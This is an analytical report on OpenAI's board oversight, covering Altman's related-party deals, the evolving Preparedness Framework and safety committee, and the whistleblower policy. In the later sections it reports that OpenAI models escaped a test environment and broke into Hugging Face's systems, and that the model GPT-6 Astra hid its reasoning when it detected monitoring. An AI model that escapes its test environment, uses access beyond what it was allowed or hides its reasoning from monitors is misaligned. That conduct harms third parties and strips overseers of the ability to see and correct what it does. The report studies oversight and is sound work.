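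The same critics object to OpenAI's relationship with Sierra, the AI company run by Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board. Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". A partner may want good prices, technical help or early access to new models, and OpenAI's managers can probably influence all three. Nobody has shown that Taylor received a favour, but he leads the board that evaluates Altman, and his company could benefit from good relations with Altman's staff. Recusing himself from votes on the Sierra contract would not remove that conflict.

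### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker near Seattle, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. He suggested that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. The Journal first reported that connection in April 2026. After the Journal began asking questions, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active.

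Because there was no contract, the directors may never have had anything to approve. A chief executive can often explore an acquisition for months before a board expects to hear about it. That freedom may be reasonable for an executive with no interest in the target, but it is risky when his family owns some of the shares. By the time the board receives a formal proposal, the two sides may already have discussed a price. If Hydrazine is the family office in which Brockman has a share, he would also have had an indirect interest in Stoke through it.

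OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing in Merge Labs, which develops links between brains and computers. Altman helped set up the company and sits on its board, but he owns no equity in it. He would not profit directly from a higher valuation, but he still has a conflict of interest because he has a duty to Merge Labs and clearly wants it to succeed. OpenAI disclosed this investment to the public at the start, which it did not do with the Helion proposal or the talks with Stoke.

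### Who proposed, negotiated and approved

| Deal | Who proposed or negotiated it | How Altman handled his interest | Who decided | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Fund, change of ownership, 2024 | Unclear | Gave up ownership and control | Unclear | In a filing of 29 March 2024 |
| Reddit, May 2024 | Lightcap led; Altman took part, he says at the board's request | Says he left the final terms to the board | OpenAI's independent directors | The deal and the stake at once; his part in the talks in May 2026 |
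| Helion, power agreement, 2024 | Altman asked the board to explore it in 2022 | Says he withdrew on both sides and did not sign | Unclear | Altman described his role in court in May 2026 |
| Helion, proposed $500 million investment | Altman proposed it | Reportedly took no part in the formal decision | OpenAI declined; the person or body is unclear | April 2026 |
| Helion, right to buy 50 gigawatts | Unclear | Says he does not know the details of the March 2026 agreement | Unclear | Spring 2026 |
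| Cerebras, December 2025 | Unclear | Says he stays out of all related-party decisions | Unclear | The deal in January 2026; the value of his stake in May |
| Stoke Space, 2025 | Altman approached the company | Unclear | No deal followed | April 2026 |

The directors' own minutes may fill many of these gaps, so the lack of public information doesn't prove that the directors were uninformed. But Altman started the discussions in all three cases where the initiator's name is known (the 2024 power agreement, the $500 million proposal and Stoke).

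### What recusal can and cannot do

Altman says he followed ordinary corporate practice. He says he disclosed his interests, let others make the final decision and, in Reddit's case, joined the talks only because the board wanted him there. His lawyers called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The trial ended without a ruling on whether the deals were proper.

There are also practical arguments in Altman's favor. He knows a lot about energy and AI start-ups partly because he has invested in so many. OpenAI might lose useful suppliers if it refused to deal with any company in his portfolio, and its directors might not hear about a good opportunity if he could never mention one of those companies. California and Delaware law both allow such deals under certain conditions, so a conflict of interest isn't in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

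Recusal removes an executive's vote, but the vote is often the least important part of his influence. Altman decides which ideas get attention at OpenAI. The employees who assess an idea know who proposed it, who owns the other company, and who has influence over their careers, so they can tell what answer Altman would like without being told.

The Helion proposal offers some evidence of this. According to the Journal's report, some employees were "unnerved" by it and avoided an internal Slack channel for discussing the investment because they worried their messages might end up in court. They feared lawsuits, not necessarily Altman, and the article does not report how many employees felt this way. Either way, if people with doubts don't write them down, a board that later asks for the records may find mainly the arguments in favour.

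However, the doubts do not seem to have been lost completely, since OpenAI turned down the investment. Employees may have passed them on in conversation, or the directors may have reached the same view independently. It is unclear from a single refusal which happened, or whether a more plausible proposal from Altman would have received equally hard questions.

OpenAI could address much of this by applying its safeguards earlier. An executive who wanted OpenAI to consider a company in which he had a stake would tell the audit committee before contacting the company or asking employees to work on the idea. The committee would then choose who evaluates the idea, if necessary from outside OpenAI, and receive the analysis directly. The same rule could cover requests to OpenAI's own investors, such as the one to SoftBank. This would slow down a few deals, but Altman could still suggest them. OpenAI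 may already have such a rule, but if it does, the reported events at Helion and Stoke suggest that it has been weak or that people have not always followed it.

### The attorneys general's letter

On the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about OpenAI's expected sale of shares to the public. Montana's Austin Knudsen led the group, joined by his counterparts from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. No court has made such a finding.

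Their stated concern was for state pension funds. Once a large company joins the main share indexes, funds that track those indexes have to buy it, so the letter described the pension funds as likely "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains. Columbia Gorge News lists what the attorneys general wanted OpenAI to disclose:

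- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that deal with OpenAI or might do so in future
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's participation for the benefit of a company in which he had a stake, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it
- the circumstances of his removal in November 2023, including the board's findings about his candour and his outside investments, and what OpenAI had done since to fix the problems
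- the arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts after the share sale

The SEC declined to comment on the letter and does not appear to have announced any action since. OpenAI confidentially filed its first paperwork for a share sale on 8 June, less than four weeks later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). SEC staff can therefore question the company about Altman's interests without the public seeing the questions or answers. In July, critics of OpenAI's structure repeated the demand for disclosure in an opinion article in Fortune (2026).

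The share sale could still reveal more about the conflict policy than any request so far, including the House committee's. US securities rules require a company going public to describe its recent transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, and its policy for approving them. OpenAI would have to publish these disclosures at least 15 days before it began marketing the shares to investors. They would probably include Helion's power agreements.

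But those rules apply mainly to transactions that a company has made or still plans to make, so they would not necessarily reveal an investment that OpenAI rejected or an acquisition that it stopped discussing. The attorneys general's request for rejected proposals would cover the $500 million Helion plan, including who at OpenAI rejected it.

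## What directors learn about model releases and safety problems

A dangerous model is harder for directors to spot than most of Altman's conflicts, which they can understand from the size of his stake and the terms of the contract. The problem first appears in a test result, and several people then decide how serious it is, how to describe it and whom to tell. OpenAI has published several versions of its rules for this process since December 2023. Over that time, directors gained a committee that can delay a release, but OpenAI dropped its written promise to send them safety reports without being asked.

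### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, when Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers were the whole board. It covered catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Staff were to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act without human direction. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

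Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model is far better than its predecessor at breaking into company networks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the finding would travel like this:

1. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, updates the model's rating and describes the evidence in a monthly report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, management and the board.
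2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, weighs the evidence. Its chair sends management the case with a draft of the next steps, and copies in the directors.
3. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision.
4. The directors can reverse it or order a different course.

The directors were to receive the paperwork "without needing to proactively ask". According to a company post quoted in *OpenAI Grants Board Veto Power* (2023), reports would go "concurrently" to management and the board. In this example, a director would learn about the model's hacking skills at the same time as Altman and could object before he made up his mind. This addresses the main lesson of the ChatGPT launch, that directors can't ask about something they have never heard of. Directors could also request an independent audit of the test results.

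However, everyone who handled the finding, including the Preparedness team, worked for management, so directors would read only what Altman's employees had chosen to write down. Management appointed the advisory group's members and chair after consulting the board, and the chair had the final say on the group's recommendations. Management could also make decisions without the group.

Staff had to repeat the tests as often as needed to detect a real change in a model's abilities, such as when the effective computing power behind it had more than doubled. The procedure might not have applied to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was a chat interface for a model that had already been available for months.

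This framework contains the clearest written duty to inform directors. OpenAI published it 81 days before the March 2024 measures, so the duty did not come from them, although the interim board may have pushed for it. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI ever sent the monthly reports.

### GPT-4o and the new safety committee

The first big test came on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had been given about a week to run the new tests before a launch date that management had already set. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

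The reporting doesn't show whether directors saw the test results before the launch. A monthly report is too slow for a model that staff test and release within a week or two. Directors would have had to rely on the separate case that the advisory group's chair was supposed to send them, and they would have had only days to read it.

On 21 May, OpenAI (2024) described its models as industry-leading in safety in an update for an international AI summit in Seoul. A week later, 81 days after the March 2024 measures, the board formed the Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). The committee's first task was to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes over 90 days.

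OpenAI hinted at only one reason, that it had begun training its next major model, but there were likely others. Earlier that month, it had dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable future systems. Toner's podcast interview, in which she accused Altman of misinforming the board about safety, came out on the day of the announcement.

A generous reading is that the board was working through its governance improvements in turn. It had announced in March that it would keep making them, and a new board with three directors who had just joined could reasonably take a few months to address safety. The December 2023 framework already gave the full board a role, so safety had some oversight in the meantime.

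Even so, the new committee suggests a large gap in the March 2024 measures. If the directors had already examined OpenAI's safety processes closely, they would hardly have needed 90 days to review them that summer. They also chose not to give the job to the Mission and Strategy committee, which suggests reviewing safety reports was not part of its work. As far as the public documents show, OpenAI's directors in March 2024, like Blue Bell's, had only management's system for monitoring safety and none of their own.

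The committee was not very independent at first. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The remaining five members were senior employees: Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, and the heads of safety systems, alignment science, security and research. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of them worked for Altman, the sixth. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, became the tenth member in June.

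Madry, whose team ran the tests, could now describe the results to outside directors in person and answer their questions. But if he thought Altman was rushing a release, he would have to say so in front of him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a vote.

### The reform of September 2024

The committee finished its review that summer, and on 16 September OpenAI announced that it was adopting its recommendations. Altman, Taylor and the staff experts left the committee, TIME reported. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board in August, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remained members.

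Kolter's arrival mattered because the board had lost its only AI researcher when Sutskever left. Between March and August 2024, the directors had no specialist outside Altman's staff who could read a technical safety report for them.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. The full board could already reverse management's decisions under the December 2023 framework, but four directors can use such a power much more easily when the chief executive is not among them. OpenAI did not explain who would judge whether the concerns had been dealt with.

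The change in how information reached the directors was less clearly an improvement. In December 2023, the team that ran the safety tests was supposed to send its own report. OpenAI later wrote that "company leadership" would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. An executive could, without lying, describe the testers' findings as "a moderate improvement in cyber skills" and leave out their worries.

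OpenAI also promised the committee regular technical reports, updates on how released models were behaving, and "regular engagement" with people from the safety and security teams. The engagement with staff is probably the most valuable of the three, since it gives directors a second source of information. It would be more useful if employees could request meetings themselves and speak without their managers present, but OpenAI did not say whether they could.

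Removing the staff experts may also have reduced what directors learn. Research on outsider-only committees by Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin suggests that insiders share less when they attend as guests than when they have a vote. The change still seems worthwhile, because Altman's absence probably makes the experts more candid. But the board could have removed only Altman and kept the head of Preparedness on the committee.

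OpenAI cited the review of its o1 model as an early example of the committee's work. The committee reviewed both the criteria for deciding whether o1 was ready and the results of its safety tests. Seeing both was better than seeing the results alone, because directors could ask whether the criteria were strict enough. But the review apparently took place before the reform, when Altman was still a member, so it does not show how the independent committee worked.

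### The 2025 version of the framework

OpenAI rewrote its procedure on 15 April 2025. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff report results on a model's hacking skills to the Safety Advisory Group in a "Capabilities Report", and the group decides whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a "Safeguards Report", and the group judges whether they are sufficient. Management then decides whether to release the model.

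Directors are involved at the end of the process. The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", may review decisions and can require reports from management. The board can still reverse a decision. But there is no longer a monthly report to the board or a promise that directors will get documents without asking. Management also no longer has to consult the board about whom it appoints to the advisory group.

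The 12 changes OpenAI listed at the back of the new version include giving less priority to safety drills, but not ending the monthly report. There may be an innocent explanation, since a monthly report to the full board makes less sense once a specialist committee gets regular briefings. The promises of September 2024 may also still apply. In a February update, OpenAI (2025) still described the committee as overseeing major releases. But those promises are in public posts, and staff follow the framework when they decide where to send a report.

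The difference matters most when the advisory group decides that a model has not crossed a threshold. The group can then recommend no further action. If the tester disagrees, the written procedure doesn't require anyone to tell the directors. The committee can demand the Capabilities Report, but a member must first suspect that it contains something worth reviewing.

The 2025 version of the framework helps with a question raised at the Musk trial about whether GPT-4 Turbo, as a new version of an existing model, had needed a safety review. The framework now covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and the Safety Advisory Group, rather than Altman, decides unclear cases. However, Altman's management team appoints the group and can act without it, and the procedure does not require anyone to notify the committee when a model is exempt.

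In September 2024, OpenAI also said that the committee would approve a new integrated safety framework. Under the 2025 procedure, the advisory group sends changes to the Preparedness Framework to management for a decision, as it does with everything else. OpenAI may have meant a different document in 2024, but if it meant the Preparedness Framework, the committee lost its role in approving the rules that determine what information it receives.

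This procedure leaves out some risks. The 2025 framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. But Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Fortune (2025), that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article gives the example of a chatbot that harms people's mental health. The committee could stop such a chatbot, but it would not receive a report about it under the framework.

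### The agreement with California

California's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation in return for a set of commitments. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the for-profit company, which makes most of the business decisions. The agreement gives him "full observation rights" at the for-profit board, so he can attend its meetings and see the safety information it receives, but he can't vote.

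This is a modest gain in information, because a board that discusses business plans may hear about a launch date months before anyone prepares a safety briefing. For example, Kolter could ask in March whether there will be enough time to test a model due in June, rather than finding out in June that there was not.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreement largely confirmed the powers the committee already had. But it made those powers harder to take away, because OpenAI can't abandon a commitment to a state attorney general as easily as it can rewrite an internal policy.

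| Version | Who writes the report | Who chooses what directors see | When directors get it | Who decides and who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Preparedness team | The team and the advisory group's chair | Every month, and with each case for management | Management decides; the board can reverse |
| May 2024 | Preparedness team | The same people, with their bosses and Altman on the new committee | As before, plus committee meetings | As before; the committee can only recommend |
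| September 2024 | Staff write, management briefs | Mainly management, but safety staff also meet the committee | At major releases, plus regular reports | Management decides; the committee can delay |
| April 2025 | Staff, for the advisory group | Mainly management, unless the committee demands more | The framework sets no date | Management decides; the committee can delay and the board can reverse |
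| October 2025 | No change | Kolter also sees what the for-profit company's board sees | Also at that board's meetings | No change |

### Kolter's testimony

Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 is the best evidence that directors do more than listen. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", Lopatto and Field reported. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

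He was speaking under oath about events he had witnessed. If he was right, the directors learned about a problem in time to act at least twice, which the old board apparently never did with ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo. His account is also a reason to take the September 2024 reform seriously, because companies often give committees powers that the committees never use.

The reports don't name the two models, explain what was wrong with them or give the length of the delays. "Requested" is a slightly odd word, since the committee had the authority to impose a delay. Management may have agreed at once, or there may have been an argument. The word "formally" suggests that the committee made informal requests too, in which case the figure of two would understate its influence.

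We would learn most from knowing who first raised the concerns behind the two delays. If safety staff went to the committee because management was ignoring them, directors had the independent source of information that the old board lacked. If Kolter found a weakness in the tests himself, that would be evidence that his expertise is useful. But if management had already decided that a model needed more work and the committee agreed, we can infer little from the delays about how well informed the directors were.

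The obvious objection to relying on the committee is that its members work part-time and get nearly all their information from management's staff. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If the committee's four members each work the five hours a week that OpenAI reported for its outside directors in 2024, they have at most 20 hours a week to check safety work. The 200 employees, if full-time, work about 8,000 hours a week, or 400 times as many.

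No board repeats the work of the people it oversees, but an audit committee has outside auditors who examine the accounts themselves and report to it directly. The Safety and Security Committee appears to have no comparable permanent staff. When OpenAI founded the committee, it said that the company would consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official, which is different from the committee hiring its own investigators.

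Kolter's two delays therefore show that the system can work when somebody brings the committee a problem, but not how many problems nobody raised. Looking at a case in which something went badly wrong helps with that question.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers described the incident as the first real case of developers losing control of an AI system in a way that researchers had long feared.

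People inside OpenAI had several chances to foresee the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that staff were not monitoring new models properly during tests. According to the report, executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The published extract doesn't mention whether the warning reached a director.

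On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by the models. On-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Many of the key events followed between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

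The first mention of the directors' involvement came on 24 July, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". A summary of OpenAI's early response by the security company DoControl also describes regular committee briefings on new controls and their effects. So at least some directors knew of the incident by 24 July, 27 days after the alert, and may have known much earlier.

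The published reports and letters on the incident do not give the date directors first heard about it or the name of the person who told them. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman for the date in a letter of 9 September (Blumenthal, 2026). He wrote two weeks after OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, which suggests that he had not found the answer there. He also asked what part the committee had played in the investigation, and whether management or the board had ever rejected its recommendations. He gave Altman until 24 September to reply.

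Directors can't fairly be expected to hear about every alert, because monitoring tools produce many false alarms and a committee that received them all would soon stop reading them. The on-call staff may have made a reasonable judgement given what they knew on 27 June. But the alert was apparently not isolated. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also cites researchers who believe that OpenAI knew by June that its models were misusing an outside website, and that the company had taken steps to stop it.

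Engineers can handle a single alert, but a safety committee should know about a series of them. Directors could have asked in June why the models kept getting around their restrictions and whether the tests should continue. If staff had sent the committee a short monthly list of serious alerts, including those they had judged harmless, it could have noticed the pattern. The list would have fit well in the monthly report that OpenAI dropped in 2025.

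OpenAI's published rules don't explicitly require staff to tell directors about safety incidents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, requires staff to assess how severe an incident is, notify the "appropriate internal teams" and work out whether the law requires a report to the authorities. Its section on incidents doesn't mention directors, although important changes to the framework itself go to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's internal incident plan is more detailed and may well cover reports to directors.

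The committee might also have missed the problem because most of its written role concerns releases. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The 2025 framework does cover internal models if they are a substantial advance, but a briefing before each major launch would not have told directors about this prototype.

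OpenAI later acknowledged, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its monitoring had a similar gap. It had concentrated on internal coding tools and its largest training runs, and had not monitored every test in which models could use software tools. Under the new rules, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Leaving that decision to staff is sensible, because no board committee can meet in half an hour. But OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether anyone sends the committee a record afterwards.

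### Who investigated the incident

Directors also need reliable information after something has gone wrong. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June alert and the decision to continue the test.

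One week of very detailed evidence may be enough for an outsider who wants to understand the models, but it doesn't cover the period a director would need to judge whether management reacted properly to the first warnings. OpenAI's own report does cover the alert, but in it the company is assessing its own staff.

The committee may have seen much more than METR and Redwood did, since directors have a legal right to the company's records. OpenAI has said that the committee oversaw the review, which could mean anything from choosing the questions and interviewing the on-call staff to listening to a weekly update. In 2023 the Special Committee itself hired the law firm WilmerHale and received its findings, whereas in 2026, according to the technical report, OpenAI engaged the advisers. The committee would have been better able to examine management's own conduct with advisers who reported to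 it.

Blumenthal argues that the incident shows the need for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. These audits would help directors as much as the public, provided that auditors could choose which period to examine.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

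This closely matches the invented finding about a model that can break into company networks, and it shows how much depends on judgement. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI tightened its security, monitored Astra more closely and paused the work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

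OpenAI could argue that it followed the framework, because it specified new safeguards and allowed only work that met them. A critic could answer that the company wrote the new standard in a few weeks, while preparing to launch the product that had to meet it. The safety committee exists for decisions like this, so its members needed to know how close Astra was to the threshold, which safeguards were untested and what the advisory group had recommended.

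OpenAI doesn't mention the committee in its posts of 7 and 18 August. This is only weak evidence that the committee wasn't involved, because the posts deal mostly with engineering. The committee may have met every few days, and might even have asked for the pause. Kolter's count of two delays dates from May, so it doesn't show whether the committee was involved.

Directors should also have heard about another problem with the model before the launch. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models and showed signs of hiding its reasoning when it detected that it was being monitored. Safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, warned that technical changes in Astra could make such investigations harder in future. If staff can't see what a model is doing, they can't report it to the committee,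 and they will in good faith give directors a reassuring briefing.

There is also some doubt about who was writing the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Under the first framework, that team was the source of everything the directors read about catastrophic risks. If OpenAI had only moved its members to other groups, the tests could continue as before, but the committee would need to know who was now responsible for telling it about bad results.

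On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and would revise it. By November it was monitoring models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Better monitoring will give staff more to report, but whether directors learn more depends on the much simpler step of restoring the rule that serious findings go to them automatically.

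### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, the day of Blumenthal's letter and six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and led work on it at OpenAI until 2021.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

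Research on bank risk committees suggests that Christiano's appointment could make a real difference, because he knows a great deal about the risk this committee oversees. A general or a lawyer can ask whether a model passed its tests, but Christiano can also ask whether it could have passed by cheating, and judge the answer. With Kolter, the committee now has at least two members who can do this, so it no longer depends on one director's technical judgement.

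He may also get information that the formal procedure doesn't provide. Safety researchers at OpenAI know his work, and some may find it easier to explain a worry to him than to a retired executive. But the dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made them feel less free to talk.

He can demand any report under the 2025 framework, and his expertise makes him much more likely than most directors to know which ones to demand. But it does not change what management has to send him, so he would still have needed someone to tell him about the alert of 27 June.

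Christiano described his role as supporting safety oversight, and he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could start by publishing how many releases it has reviewed, which ones it delayed and why, and how soon it heard about each serious incident, leaving out technical details where necessary.

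## The whistleblower hotline and staff reports to the board

Of the four March 2024 measures, the whistleblower hotline is the most likely to give directors information that management has not selected. Executives choose what goes into disclosure forms and committee briefings. An engineer who knows that a model did not get a safety review can report it through the hotline without going through Altman or her own manager. But OpenAI's own staff receive the reports and decide which ones to pass on to directors.

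The hotline, which OpenAI calls the Integrity Line, was a real addition, since OpenAI had reported on its 2020 tax return that it had no written whistleblower policy. OpenAI (2026) dates the line to April 2024 in a post about its whistleblowing policy, but it told senators in July 2024 that the line began in March. Staff may have had to wait a few weeks after the announcement to use it.

### The policy of October 2024

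OpenAI published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) seven months after it announced the hotline. This makes the hotline the only one of the four measures whose rules outsiders can read. OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish such a policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff.

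| Question | OpenAI's rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Officers, employees and extended workers | Whether former staff may |
| About what? | Breaches of law or company policy, including on AI safety and conflicts of interest | How to treat a danger that breaks no rule |
| By which channels? | A manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports | Whether staff can write to a director |
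| Who investigates? | "Dedicated functions" within the company | Who handles a report about the chief executive or the legal team |
| When do directors see it? | "Certain categories" of concern go directly to the audit committee | Which categories, how quickly, and who sorts them |
| What protects the reporter? | A ban on retaliation for good-faith reports and on trying to identify anonymous reporters; freedom to go to government agencies | Who investigates if management is accused of retaliation |

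If the "certain categories" of reports that go to the audit committee include breaches of the conflict policy, a purchasing employee who noticed an executive's undeclared shares in a supplier could alert directors. The committee could then catch omissions from the yearly disclosure forms. But the categories may cover only accounting and audit matters, the traditional work of an audit committee.

OpenAI handles concerns about "business or policy decisions", such as product launches and research plans, separately, by referring them to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee who thought a launch was rushed but could not point to a broken rule would therefore have her complaint sent to the people running the launch. No company could ask its board to settle every argument about a product, but OpenAI's former directors said launches were among the things they had not heard about. The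 policy also does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which could by then delay a release.

### The revision of January 2026

OpenAI's thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) replaced a three-page document. It has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that a model could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes and weak monitoring. The Compliance team, which runs the Integrity Line, reviews these concerns with experts and can then send them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate".

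Toner's three complaints can be used to test the hotline. An employee who knew in November 2023 that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped a required review could have reported it under either version, as could one who knew of an executive's undeclared stake in a supplier. The hotline would probably not have helped with ChatGPT, because it depends on someone noticing a problem. Staff did not expect ChatGPT to be important, and few of them would have known that the directors were unaware of it.

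The two employees' warning about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident is a harder test of the policy. Weak monitoring is on OpenAI's 2026 list of safety concerns, so they could have gone to Compliance if the revised policy was already in force. But Compliance's task is to check whether "the right decision makers" have acted on enough information. Top executives had reportedly read the warning and decided to continue the tests, so Compliance could have closed the matter without telling a director.

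The procedure is therefore better at catching warnings that got lost than warnings that executives heard and rejected. Directors most need to hear about the rejected ones, because management has already decided against the employees who raised them.

OpenAI's 2026 wording is weaker than its 2024 wording in one respect. In 2024 it described a process for sending certain concerns directly to the audit committee. In 2026 it wrote that it "may also notify" the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. The practice may be the same, but the later text leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the report.

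AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and found that the new policy fully or partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But AIWI found no direct way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to reach the Safety and Security Committee, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

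California may have done more than OpenAI to get staff reports to directors. AIWI reads the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as requiring AI companies to report whistleblowing activity to their officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy doesn't promise such reports, though the company may send them anyway. A legally required quarterly report is much better than a notification that Compliance may or may not send. However, the law covers serious AI risks, so the required reports probably wouldn't include a complaint about an executive's shareholding.

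### The exit agreements and the complaint to the regulator

In May 2024, about two months after OpenAI announced the hotline, the news site Vox revealed that the company had made departing employees promise never to criticise it. Those who broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI released former employees from these terms later that month. In a letter to senators on 31 July, it pledged not to enforce them unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

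It is unclear whether directors knew about the terms before Vox published them. They were unlikely to have found out through the hotline, because it had only just opened and the agreements bound former employees, whom the October 2024 policy does not cover. A current employee could have complained, but the legal team, which was among those receiving complaints, had probably helped write the agreements.

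The agreements may also have deprived directors of a good source of information. Former employees can speak about safety more freely than current staff because they no longer have a manager to fear. But a former employee with a large stake in OpenAI might have wondered whether even a private warning to a director would count as criticism.

On 4 June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn about risks. TechRepublic reported that one demand was for an anonymous way to report concerns to companies, regulators or independent organisations. OpenAI had announced an anonymous Integrity Line three months earlier, so its employees either did not know about it or thought it inadequate. The second seems more likely, because the line did not reach regulators or independent organisations. The letter also addressed other AI companies, which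 may have had no such line.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers took the next complaint outside the company, telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, they alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. Directors would have learned of the complaint by 13 July, when The Washington Post reported it.

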